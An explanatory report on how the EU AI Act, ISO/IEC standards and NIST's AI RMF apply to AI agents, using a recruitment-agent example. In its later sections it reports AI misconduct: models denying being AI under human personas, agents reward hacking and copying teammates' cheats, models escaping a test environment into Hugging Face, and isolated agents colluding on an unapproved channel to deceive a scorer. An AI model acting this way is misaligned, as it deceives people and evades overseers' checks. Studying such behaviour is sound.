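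The overlays may matter more than the AI RMF, at least for suppliers to the government. Federal agencies already have to apply controls from SP 800-53 to their information systems. Once an agent overlay exists, an agency that buys an agent will have a ready-made list of controls to put in its contract.

Regulators and courts may treat voluntary texts as a measure of reasonable care. Pillsbury writes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect, especially in finance. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that regulators, agencies and people suing a company could use NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark. Both law firms advise on compliance, but their forecasts are plausible because a judge deciding whether a company was careful needs something to compare it with.

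The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks and has its own powers over them, has given its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, including agents. The framework covers human control, outside suppliers, documentation and testing. A bank that has organised its records around the AI RMF should have much of this material ready, but it must still satisfy the examiner, and NIST has no role in that decision.

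Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under September's voluntary White House accord. NIST would be an obvious body to help write them, but the deadline does not mean that it will. Until the standards are published, companies that signed the accord cannot assume that following the AI RMF will satisfy them.

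## How do the law and the standards line up for one agent?

For the recruitment agent from the earlier example, the AI Act, the ISO/IEC standards and the AI RMF overlap most on technical records, so its builder can use one system description, one log and one risk record for all three. The three overlap least on what to tell applicants. Neither the AI RMF nor the main ISO/IEC standards specify how to tell an applicant that an AI system is interviewing her, or how to explain why it ranked her low.

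### The agent's work, from model to rejection

Suppose the logistics company starts using the agent in January 2028, when the rules for Annex III systems apply, and the software company first sold it that month. (If the software company had sold a copy before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties would wait until it significantly changed the design.) The agent now also interviews applicants by chat. The work has six stages:

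1. The model's provider gives the software company its documentation, and the two sign an agreement on further information and help.
2. The software company builds the agent, assesses its risks, writes the technical documentation and the instructions, and registers the agent in the EU database.
3. The logistics company tells its workers, their representatives and the applicants that it uses the agent.
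4. Applicant 87 opens the chat. A line above the first question tells her that an AI system is interviewing her for the logistics company. She mentions that she has a foreign driving licence.
5. The licence-checking agent finds no licence, so the recruitment agent moves her from 12th to 171st place. The log records her answer, the report and the move.
6. The recruiter approves the rejection and the agent e-mails it. Applicant 87 asks why, and the logistics company uses the log to explain.

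The rejection e-mail needs no second notice, because applicant 87 already knows from the chat that she is dealing with AI. The e-mail would probably need a notice if the applicant had skipped the interview and could reply to it. According to the law firm Covington's analysis of the May 2026 draft of the Guidelines, a job portal that only passes on the agent's messages does not become a deployer.

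Article 50(4) does not apply here, because it covers deep fakes and published texts, not private e-mails. Article 50(3) covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which a typed interview does not normally involve. If the logistics company switched to video and had the agent read applicants' emotions, a notice would probably not make this lawful, because the European Commission lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the Act's prohibited practices.

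Because the agent and the model come from different firms, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model.

### The duties and their closest matches

A crosswalk is a table that pairs parts of one document with similar parts of another. The table below takes its pairs of ISO/IEC 42001 controls and AI RMF subcategories, and the codes in brackets, from a crosswalk on NIST's website. An asterisk marks a pair that is instead inferred from the wording of the two texts. The crosswalk does not cover the Act, so the link from each article of the Act to its pair is also an inference.

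| Duty | Owed by | From | Closest ISO/IEC element | Closest AI RMF subcategory | Evidence to keep | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the model (Article 53) | Model provider | 2 August 2025 | 42001, suppliers (B.10.3) | Manage 3.1 | Documents received, with dates and model version | Error rates when the model uses tools |
| Notice in the interview (Article 50(1))* | Software company | 2 August 2026 | 42001, information for interested parties (B.8.5) | Measure 2.8 | Screenshots; tests in which applicants ask if it is human | How hard the notice must be to suppress |
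| Marking of generated text (Article 50(2))* | Software company | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | None for plain text | Measure 2.8 | Results of watermark tests | Messages too short for a watermark |
| Risk record behind the instructions (Article 9) | Software company | 2 December 2027 | 42001, risk assessment (6.1.2) | Map 5.1 | Risks to applicants, tests and remaining risks | How much risk to applicants is acceptable |
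| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Software company | 2 December 2027 | 42001, technical documentation (B.6.2.7) | Measure 2.9 | A description of each version | An agreed way to describe tools and permissions |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Software company builds the function; whoever controls the logs keeps them | 2 December 2027 | 42001, event logs (B.6.2.8); 24970 | Measure 2.4 | Log of each run; reasons for the choice of events | A minimum list of events for agents |
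| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Software company | 2 December 2027 | 42001, information for users (B.8.2); 12792 | Map 2.2 | Every version; tests with recruiters | How to measure the accuracy of a ranking |
| Supplier agreements (Article 25(4)) | Software company and its suppliers | 2 December 2027 | 42001, suppliers (B.10.3) | Govern 6.1 | Signed agreements | Reporting failures back to the model's provider |
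| Registration (Article 49) | Software company | 2 December 2027 in practice | None | None | Database entry | The whole duty |
| Notices to workers and applicants (Article 26(7) and (11))* | Logistics company | 2 December 2027 | 42001, information for interested parties (B.8.5) | Measure 2.8 | Dated copies | What to tell applicants |
| Reports of risks and serious incidents (Article 26(5))* | Logistics company | 2 December 2027 | 42001, communication of incidents (B.8.4) | Manage 4.3 | Reports, with times and recipients | Passing reports on to the model's provider |
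| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Logistics company | 2 December 2027 in practice | 42001, information for users (B.8.2) | Measure 2.9 | The explanation and the log entries behind it | How to explain one decision to the person affected |

"In practice" means that the article is outside the postponed part of the Act but depends on the agent's classification as high-risk.

The crosswalk is weakest on informing people. It pairs Measure 2.8, the subcategory on transparency risks, with controls on data, impact assessment, responsible objectives and risk assessment, but not with the controls on information for users, information for interested parties or event logs. A company that used the crosswalk to move from Measure 2.8 to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore produce a thorough risk assessment without writing any notices.

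The crosswalk makes a similarly odd match for incidents. It pairs Manage 4.3, which covers telling the relevant parties about incidents, with the general control on information for interested parties, and leaves out the control "Communication of incidents", which is plainly closer.

### Who made the crosswalks, and how

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider of the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk. NIST staff check that a submitted crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately, compares it with a free resource and is not an advertisement. A listing does not mean that NIST endorses the resource, or that either the resource or the AI RMF fully covers the other.

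Microsoft worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It listed clauses and controls beside each subcategory but did not explain its choices or rate how close the matches are. The list also contains some small errors. For example, it labels control B.2.2 "AI policy" in most places but "Customers" once, so a company should check each reference against the published standard.

INCITS/AI, a US standards group, made less detailed crosswalks in August 2025. One of them, also on NIST's website, compares the AI RMF with a draft of ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment standard. It uses the AI RMF's 19 categories, which contain the subcategories, and leaves eight of them blank. The blanks include the three categories on third-party components and suppliers. Microsoft did find matches for third-party risks, but in a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, so both results can be right. A builder who relied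 on ISO/IEC 42005 alone could overlook the licence-checking agent, which caused applicant 87's rejection. Another INCITS/AI crosswalk on NIST's website compares the risk management guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 only with whole functions such as Govern and Map.

All of these ISO/IEC crosswalks use version 1.0 of the AI RMF, so companies will have to recheck them when NIST finishes version 2.0. NIST's list has only one comparison with EU law, which dates from January 2023 and covers the proposed AI Act. Lawmakers later changed that proposal considerably.

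The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, instead started from the Act's requirements and assessed how far the standards covered them. Its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that international standards partially covered the requirements, and that standards bodies already planned European standards for many of the gaps. That study also predates the final Act. A year later, the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* took the final text into account and described ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, though some of the standard's clauses could be reused.

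LexisNexis' *ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act* (2024) was more favourable, concluding that following the ISO standard could sometimes be enough to meet a legal duty. This may be true of a single measure, such as a well-designed procedure for keeping documents. For the management system as a whole, the JRC's view has proved more accurate, since the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as a basis for the presumption of conformity.

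Of these mappings, only the one by Nannini and colleagues is about agents, and it starts from what an agent does. For a recruitment agent, they connect actions such as ranking candidates and drafting rejections to the employment entry in Annex III, the data protection rule on automated decisions and the draft European standard on bias. Because they inferred the content of most draft standards from the Act, a builder can use their mapping to find which standard to read, but not which clause applies.

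### Records that serve all three

The system description is the easiest record to use for both the law and the standards. In 2024, the JRC wrote that ISO/IEC's transparency taxonomy, then unpublished, could be a solid foundation for Article 13 if it covered the risks to individuals and society. The published version, ISO/IEC 12792, has headings on society, workers and consumers, so it partly meets that condition.

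The software company could describe the agent once under these headings and also list its tools and permissions. The full description would go into the technical documentation, and the parts that recruiters need would go into the instructions. The entry on foreign licences would also serve as the record of knowledge limits under Map 2.2. When the company adds a tool, it can update one master text instead of three documents that may contradict each other.

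One log can also serve the Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and Measure 2.4. The JRC suggested that a standard could set the minimum content of every log, including times, versions, user actions and decisions, and some data specific to AI. The earlier extract from run 4471 has the times, the agent's version and the recruiter's decision, but not the language model's version. The software company should add it so that, if the agent suddenly started treating every licence report as correct, an investigator could see whether this began when the model's provider released an update.

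The JRC also expects standards to require a logging plan that the builder implements, tests and documents. The software company could test its plan by feeding the agent a false licence report and giving the log to an employee who does not know about the report. If the employee can't find out why the applicant fell in the ranking, the log needs more detail.

One entry in the risk record can describe what might happen, to whom, how likely and severe it is, and what the company has done about it. This suits Article 9, the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, and Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of impacts. For the Act, the JRC also expects testing to show that the measures work. If the company writes that recruiters check foreign licences by hand, it would also have to test this with sample applications and count how many mistakes the recruiters catch.

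### Risk to the company and risk to applicants

Two companies can keep the same risk record and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whose risk they measure. Suppose the recruitment agent handles 1,000 applications a year, 40 of them from people with foreign licences. The licence-checking agent fails to find 20 of those licences, and the recruitment agent moves all 20 applicants down the list.

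This error affects 2% of all applications, and the logistics company still fills its jobs with qualified people. But the error affects 50% of applications from people with foreign licences. Many of them are probably migrants, so the error may also be unlawful discrimination. An average over all applicants would hide the 50% error rate, which is one reason the instructions must, where appropriate, state how well the agent performs for particular groups.

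ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and groups. But the organisation weighs the result within a system for managing risks to its own objectives, so it could record the harm to the 20 applicants and accept it. Article 9 of the Act leaves less choice, because the provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as technically feasible through the agent's design before it may judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

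The AI RMF falls between the two because it covers harm to people outside the organisation but lets the organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for learning from how companies apply the Act, describes the AI RMF as voluntary, risk-based guidance for use within one organisation, and builds its own model on binding legal requirements instead.

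European standards experts knew about this difference when they planned their work. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context". The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the general approach is to use international standards where possible and write new ones where the international standards do not align with the Act.

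Shared vocabulary makes it easy to miss that "transparency" can mean informing different people. According to another crosswalk on NIST's website, the AI RMF and two ISO/IEC standards on AI development and applications were developed independently but share some foundations in the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989. Article 13 and ISO/IEC 42001's control on information for users both concern what the logistics company and its recruiters learn, so the software company can satisfy both without telling applicant 87 anything.

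### What the law requires but no standard specifies

Even a builder who puts applicants first will not find a number that separates an acceptable agent from an unacceptable one. Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the European AI Office, write that there is no consensus on the thresholds that show compliance for properties such as bias, accuracy and explainability. An agent that misses half of all foreign licences clearly misses too many, but it is much harder to say whether missing one in 50 would be acceptable.

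Much will therefore depend on expert judgement, and Buscemi and colleagues recommend documenting how assessors reach it. The software company should choose its threshold before running the test and record who chose it and why. Otherwise an authority may suspect that the company set the threshold to match the agent's result.

The notices and explanations for applicants are just as open. A company could at least test an explanation by showing it to a few people and asking what the applicant should do next. If the explanation for applicant 87 is good, they will say she should send a copy of her licence. An explanation that refers only to "several factors, including an automated assessment" would fail this test.

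The standards also omit the duties of the model's provider, although the JRC writes that the European standards should work for high-risk systems built on general-purpose models. The ISO/IEC control on suppliers and Manage 3.1, on monitoring third-party risks, call for the software company to examine its suppliers. Neither obliges a supplier to answer, so the company can follow both and still not know how often the model misuses tools.

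### What a certified company would still have to do

Suppose the software company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows the AI RMF. It must already show the notice in the chat and mark the agent's texts where this is technically feasible. To sell the agent in January 2028, it must also:

- assess the risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, and test its measures against them;
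- bring its management system into line with Article 17, most easily by following EN 18286;
- complete the technical documentation;
- carry out the conformity assessment, sign the EU declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, by which a maker declares that its product meets EU rules;
- register the agent and file its instructions in the EU database;
- sign agreements with the model's provider and the licence-checking company;
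- monitor the agent after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The certificate helps most with the management system and the technical documentation, because the company will already have procedures and people for this work. LexisNexis lists CE marking and cooperation duties among what ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the rules apply, so the software company should draft its plan before the guidance is published and adjust it afterward.

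The logistics company cannot rely on the software company's certificate to meet its own duties. It must inform workers and applicants, have competent people oversee the agent, keep the logs it controls, report serious incidents and explain decisions. Under the amended Article 4, which already applies, it must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The Act now provides for Commission guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26, which could settle what a notice to applicants should contain.

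Data protection law adds a problem that neither the certificate nor the AI RMF solves. Nannini and colleagues list the restrictions on fully automated decisions among the rules that apply to recruitment agents. A recruiter who approves 150 rejections in nine seconds has probably not made those decisions in any meaningful sense. The logistics company would have to give her more time, smaller batches and the reason for each large drop in the ranking. With those reasons, she could have noticed that applicant 87 had mentioned a foreign licence in the interview.

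## What do agents on the market disclose today?

At the end of 2025, most widely used agents came with little public information about their safety, and most had no documented practice of telling people that they were AI. Researchers gathered nearly all of this evidence before Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers also had little guidance at the time. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues wrote that the AI Office had published none specific to agents. The studies therefore show what providers disclosed before Article 50 applied, not whether they comply now.

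### What the developers of 30 agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, selected from 95 candidates. Each had to work with little supervision, change things through tools, handle many kinds of task, and either attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. The sample has 12 chat products such as ChatGPT Agent, five browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 business platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. It excludes specialised products, such as the recruitment agent in the earlier example.

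Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information about each agent from its website, documentation and other public sources, and a colleague checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the results, but only four of them sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test how the agents behave, so the results may leave out behavior that developers have not documented.

| What the researchers recorded | Agents out of 30 |
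|---|---|
| Reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| A safety report ("system card") on the agent itself | 4 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No public information on outside safety tests | 23 |
| Published scores on capability tests | 9 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented practice of disclosing that it is AI | 21 |
| Support for marking generated media | 3 |
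| Published identifiers by which websites can recognise it | 7 |

Only four agents had their own safety reports: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of other agents published, at most, a report on the underlying model. A model report is a poor substitute because many of an agent's risks come from its tools, memory and permissions.

Business platforms published the least about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety fields on these platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. These companies more often point to security and management certificates, including ISO/IEC 42001. HubSpot, for example, says an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it published neither the method nor the results.

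The AI Act mostly does not require providers to publish such documents, so these gaps are not necessarily breaches. The figures measure public disclosure, and a company that publishes nothing may still have complete documentation ready for regulators to inspect.

The findings on monitoring are more worrying for future deployers. Ten agents showed users a detailed record of the agent's actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The public documents for many business platforms don't make clear whether a customer can follow individual runs. A company that wants to use one of these platforms for recruitment should find this out before buying.

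### Do agents admit to being AI?

Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. They conclude that most agents do not disclose this by default, but the evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because some of the 21 may well show a notice that no public document mentions.

They also found that business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer. This satisfies Article 50(1) only if the customer is itself the provider, for instance because it uses the platform to build an agent under its own name.

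*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models disclose that they are AI when nobody has designed for disclosure. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models directly what they were, in 20 phrasings such as "Are you a human?" They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a company gives a model before a conversation, and collected 7,000 text answers from each of six models. They counted an evasive answer as a failure to disclose.

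| System prompt | Share of text answers that disclosed AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models, but much lower for Hume's EVI |
| Play a named human character | Under 50% for most models |
| Play the character and never break from it | Lower still |
| Play the character and never admit to being AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The last row matches the earlier case of "Thomas from customer service". One line of instructions was enough to suppress disclosure in all six models. Even with an added instruction to always disclose when asked, the models disclosed less than 25% of the time.

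Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer this question honestly whatever their instructions. They argue that a company can leave a label off its website and that a telephone call has no screen to show one. The main objection is that honesty spoils role-play, which many users want. They respond by separating what a system is from the role it plays, so that a model could claim to be someone's maths tutor but not to be human. Honest answers would not help people who never think to ask, as the researchers accept, so they cannot replace the notice under Article 50(1).

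A provider that did not train its agent's model can still add a filter, a separate program that recognises questions about identity and replaces evasive answers. It should test the filter by phone as well as in writing. Gausen and colleagues, who tested models in text, also tested two of them in speech. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while the results for Hume's model were mixed.

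The experiment is limited evidence about compliance. It used single questions in English, and its models, including GPT-4o, are older than those in today's leading agents. It also tested models rather than products, and a product can display a banner whatever its model answers. But a banner alone is no longer enough under the Guidelines, which also call for disclosure when someone asks.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) used less direct questions. Diep told 16 freely downloadable models to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, and asked how they had acquired their expertise. The main experiment produced 19,200 answers. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no human persona, but in an average of 36.2% when they had one. Some described years at medical school and thousands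 of operations.

The models disclosed in 60.1% of answers when given the persona of a financial adviser but in 24.0% as a neurosurgeon, so a provider that tests one role learns little about another. Choosing a larger model did not ensure disclosure either, because models of similar size differed widely.

These questions did not ask whether the speaker was an AI, so the results do not show that the models would have denied being one. The results are still relevant to the Guidelines, which expect disclosure when an exchange suggests that someone is confused, as a person who asks a chatbot where it trained as a surgeon probably is.

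Diep also tried to increase disclosure within the neurosurgeon role. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%, but an instruction to answer honestly "if asked about your true nature" raised it to 66.6%. The effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points for one model to a rise of almost 90 for another. A provider should therefore include such a sentence, which is easy to add, but it cannot assume that the sentence works without testing its own agent.

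### How many systems mark what they generate?

Only three of the 30 agents in the Index supported marking generated media. Many agents use image generators as tools, and in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) surveyed 50 widely used ones. They made at least two pictures with each. One prompt asked for a PhD student, and the other usually for a deep fake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then read the providers' documentation, inspected the files' metadata and ran the watermark detectors they could obtain.

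Nineteen systems in the survey (38%) put machine-readable marks on their images, although five of these marked only some images. Twelve systems used metadata. Only Google's Gemini used both metadata and an invisible watermark. The Marking Code now requires both for images, so nearly every system surveyed would have needed new technology to comply.

Eight of the ten systems whose model and product came from the same company had marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that a company's marks did not automatically carry over when another firm used its model. The provider of an agent that calls an outside image generator should therefore check the files its agent delivers rather than rely on the model company's description of its own product.

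The survey may have missed some marks because the researchers could run detectors for only two kinds of invisible watermark. Meta, for example, had not released a detector for its own watermark. But a mark that outsiders cannot detect would not satisfy Article 50(2) anyway.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems (18%) put one on the picture, but in five of those the user could remove it, for instance by paying for a subscription. In the other four (8%), the label always stayed on. Rijsbosch and colleagues treated each generator's provider as also being the deployer that must label deep fakes. This is doubtful where a customer makes and publishes the picture, so the 8% figure describes how products were designed and is weak evidence of who would have broken the law. The researchers say they were not testing compliance, since the duty did not yet apply.

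The only case to report for text is an audit described in *Governance-as-Code* (2026). The audited system wrote 3,500 marketing items a day, none with a machine-readable mark. Its documentation stated that it generated content, but this information was not attached to the texts. One system cannot show how common the problem is, and the marking duty may not yet have applied to it.

Large providers have changed their products since these surveys. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, by August 2026 OpenAI was using content credentials together with Google's SynthID watermark and had extended them to audio. OpenAI planned to add text later. Google had deployed a text watermark in 2024, well before Anthropic announced its own. The Marking Code has gained many signatories since August, when it had just over 180.

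Outsiders still need a way to check that companies that sign the Marking Code do what they promised. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 does not require an independent audit of marks or a shared test for them, and lets companies control access to their own detectors. Repeating the 2025 survey with the detection tools that signatories must offer would be a good first measure of whether the marking duty has worked, at least for images.

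### Can websites recognise an agent?

An agent can also identify itself to the websites it visits. Article 50(1) does not require this, because a web server is not a person. Website owners still want to know which visitors are agents, for example to block unwanted traffic or to charge for access. A shop's software could also use this information to warn the employee who answers the live chat.

Browsers normally identify themselves to a website with a short text called a user-agent string. Seven of the agents in the Index published a stable string and the internet addresses they use, so that websites could verify them. Another six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which makes them look like ordinary visitors. The developer of one agent, Browser Use, advertised that the agent browses "like a human".

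ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that digitally signed its requests. Websites can check the signature against a key that OpenAI has published, and it is much harder to fake than a line of text.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether websites could recognise agents that do not identify themselves. Seven agents booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a website built for the study, with 1,000 trials for each agent, and 56 students did the same tasks. The agents' mouse movements and typing distinguished them from the students. Their pointers jumped straight to each button, while a human's travels across the screen, and several agents pasted text in one go or typed faster than a human could.

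A program trained on these differences could distinguish the agents from humans, and from one another, almost perfectly. It did much worse on a kind of task that was not in its training data, unless it also used technical details about the browser. Developers could also make future agents move more like people, so this method may not work for long.

Existing protection was weaker. The free blocking tools from Cloudflare, a website security company, fully stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus. Wang and colleagues think this was probably because Manus identifies itself. Four others (OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern) did not take part in the voluntary system for signed requests. Websites may therefore block an agent that identifies itself while its less open competitors still get through, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents.

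Perplexity, by contrast, argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches a page for its user, and so need not follow the rules that websites set for automated crawlers. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison is reasonable for reading a public page. It is weaker when a person has to respond, because that person would treat a human assistant and an AI differently, and Article 50(1) gives them the right to know they are dealing with an AI.

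None of these measurements shows whether people received a notice. For example, Wang and colleagues recorded how the agents typed their forum posts but did not record whether readers could see that an AI had written them.

### Does knowing help people?

Article 50(1) rests on the assumptions that people cannot always recognise AI and that they are better off knowing when they are dealing with it. The first is well supported. Gausen and colleagues cite one study in which experienced academic reviewers struggled to tell ChatGPT's abstracts from human ones, and another in which language models passed for human in conversation.

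Evidence for the second is thinner and mostly indirect. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which people trusted a conversational system more when it spoke with authority, and warning them beforehand that it might make mistakes did not reduce their trust. In a 2026 study of financial advice by Reani and colleagues, people who saw the system as more human-like also tended to trust it more. Voices may strengthen the effect. Gausen and colleagues review research in which listeners perceived a synthetic voice as more of a person than written text, even when they knew it was artificial.

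These results suggest that a notice may inform people without making them more careful. However, the results are about warnings of mistakes, and people may respond differently to a notice that the speaker is an AI. Researchers could test this directly by making the same telephone call to two groups, giving only one group the notice, and comparing what people revealed or agreed to.

Even if trust did not change, the notice would let a tenant, for example, ask for a human or decide not to mention an illness. But partial compliance could make the agents that break the rule more convincing. Diep suggests that people who get used to disclosure in one place may expect it everywhere, so they might take silence as a sign that they are dealing with a human. Nobody has yet tested this.

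### Enforcement since August 2026

Many Member States were late preparing for enforcement, which began on 2 August. They should have named a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to 高.

Denmark had still not appointed its national supervisor on 6 August, which left Danes without a national route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Germany was further ahead than Gleiss Lutz's account suggested. The German implementing law applied from 29 July and gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), which draws on the regulator's press release.

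A provider may therefore face the same duty everywhere but be much more likely to be inspected in some countries than in others. Schrepel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, after mapping national AI laws and bills since 2021. More than half of these laws and bills apply the AI Act, and Schrepel considers uneven enforcement a greater challenge for the single market than differences between national rules.

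The AI Office, which supervises ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Google's agents, had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, and that splitting authority between the AI Office and national bodies may delay action. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement.

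Checking a notice needs less expertise than evaluating a model. An inspector can call a company's agent, listen for the notice and ask whether it is human. Repeating the call with the question phrased differently would show whether the answer is reliable, much as in the experiment by Gausen and colleagues.

The AI Office has also opened three reporting channels. One takes complaints from the public, and another lets people who work with AI providers report breaches confidentially. The third is for companies that build on a general-purpose model and believe its provider has not met its duties, including those on documentation. The builder of the recruitment agent could use this channel if the model's provider withheld information about the model's limits.

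*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The questions show that the Commission is willing to approach the largest companies, but they concern model safety and provide no evidence on whether agents give the notices that Article 50 requires.

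Developers' descriptions also reveal little about breaches. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how the information pages for models and datasets on Hugging Face refer to the Act, and found only two whose owners pointed to a possible violation. One was about a dataset without a licence, not about notices or marks. People rarely report themselves or their suppliers in public, so the low count does not show that breaches are rare.

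## Will the rules and standards keep up with what agents do?

The AI Act's transparency rules suit a system that its provider tests for a stated purpose before it deals directly with people. Agents increasingly work through other agents, change as they build up memories, misreport what they have done and take on tasks that nobody planned. The duty to disclose that an agent is AI still works fairly well in these situations because it does not depend on how the agent operates. The duties to document and log what an agent does work less well, and they cover only high-risk agents.

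### Agents that work through other agents

Suppose Lena Novak's agent from the earlier example asks another company's booking agent to find a table, and the booking agent calls the restaurant. The two agents don't have to tell each other that they are AI systems. But the booking company, as the provider of the agent making the call, must ensure that the restaurant's employee is told the caller is an AI system.

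Lena's agent never speaks to the employee, but the European Commission also applies the duty to such indirect contact. The agent's provider should therefore design it to tell the booking agent who the table is for. Otherwise the booking agent cannot say who it is acting for.

It is less clear whose name the booking agent should give. The Guidelines refer to the "person" on whose behalf an agent acts, so "I am calling for another AI agent" would not be enough. Naming Lena makes sense, since the meal is for her. But the Guidelines do not expressly require each provider in a chain to pass the name on, and the fourth or fifth agent may never receive it.

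Most exchanges in such a chain never reach a person, yet they can change how the agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task in order to pass an automatic check. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied what it contained:

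- When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated.
- Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.
- After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.
- On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.
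- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A provider that tests each agent alone could miss this, because agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. Suppose the software company from the earlier example splits its recruitment agent into ten sub-agents, and one starts inventing scores for CVs it has not opened. The company would have to remove those scores from the shared record as well as reject them, because the other nine sub-agents could otherwise still see them. Its log would also have to show what each sub-agent had seen.

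Some dangers arise only when agents interact. Nannini and colleagues cite research on hidden collusion and on attacks split into parts that each look harmless. They conclude that companies must control the channel between agents, because securing each agent separately does not stop such attacks.

An incident in July 2026 shows how large this hidden traffic can become. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. (This was the same episode in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.)

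Article 50 would not cover messages like these even in a finished product. The General-Purpose AI Code's rule on considering collusion is more relevant, but the results go to the authorities, not to the companies that connect their agents to someone else's.

### Agents that change through use

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

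An agent can change without anyone releasing a new version. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this happens, applied here to the recruitment agent:

| Kind of change | Example | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected adaptation | The agent chooses between tools that the provider has documented | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it |
| Continued learning | The model's weights change as it learns from recruiters' decisions | Possibly, if the provider did not foresee and test it |
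| Emergent drift | The agent remembers that recruiters often reject people with career gaps, and starts ranking such people lower | Probably, if it affects compliance, but the provider may not notice |

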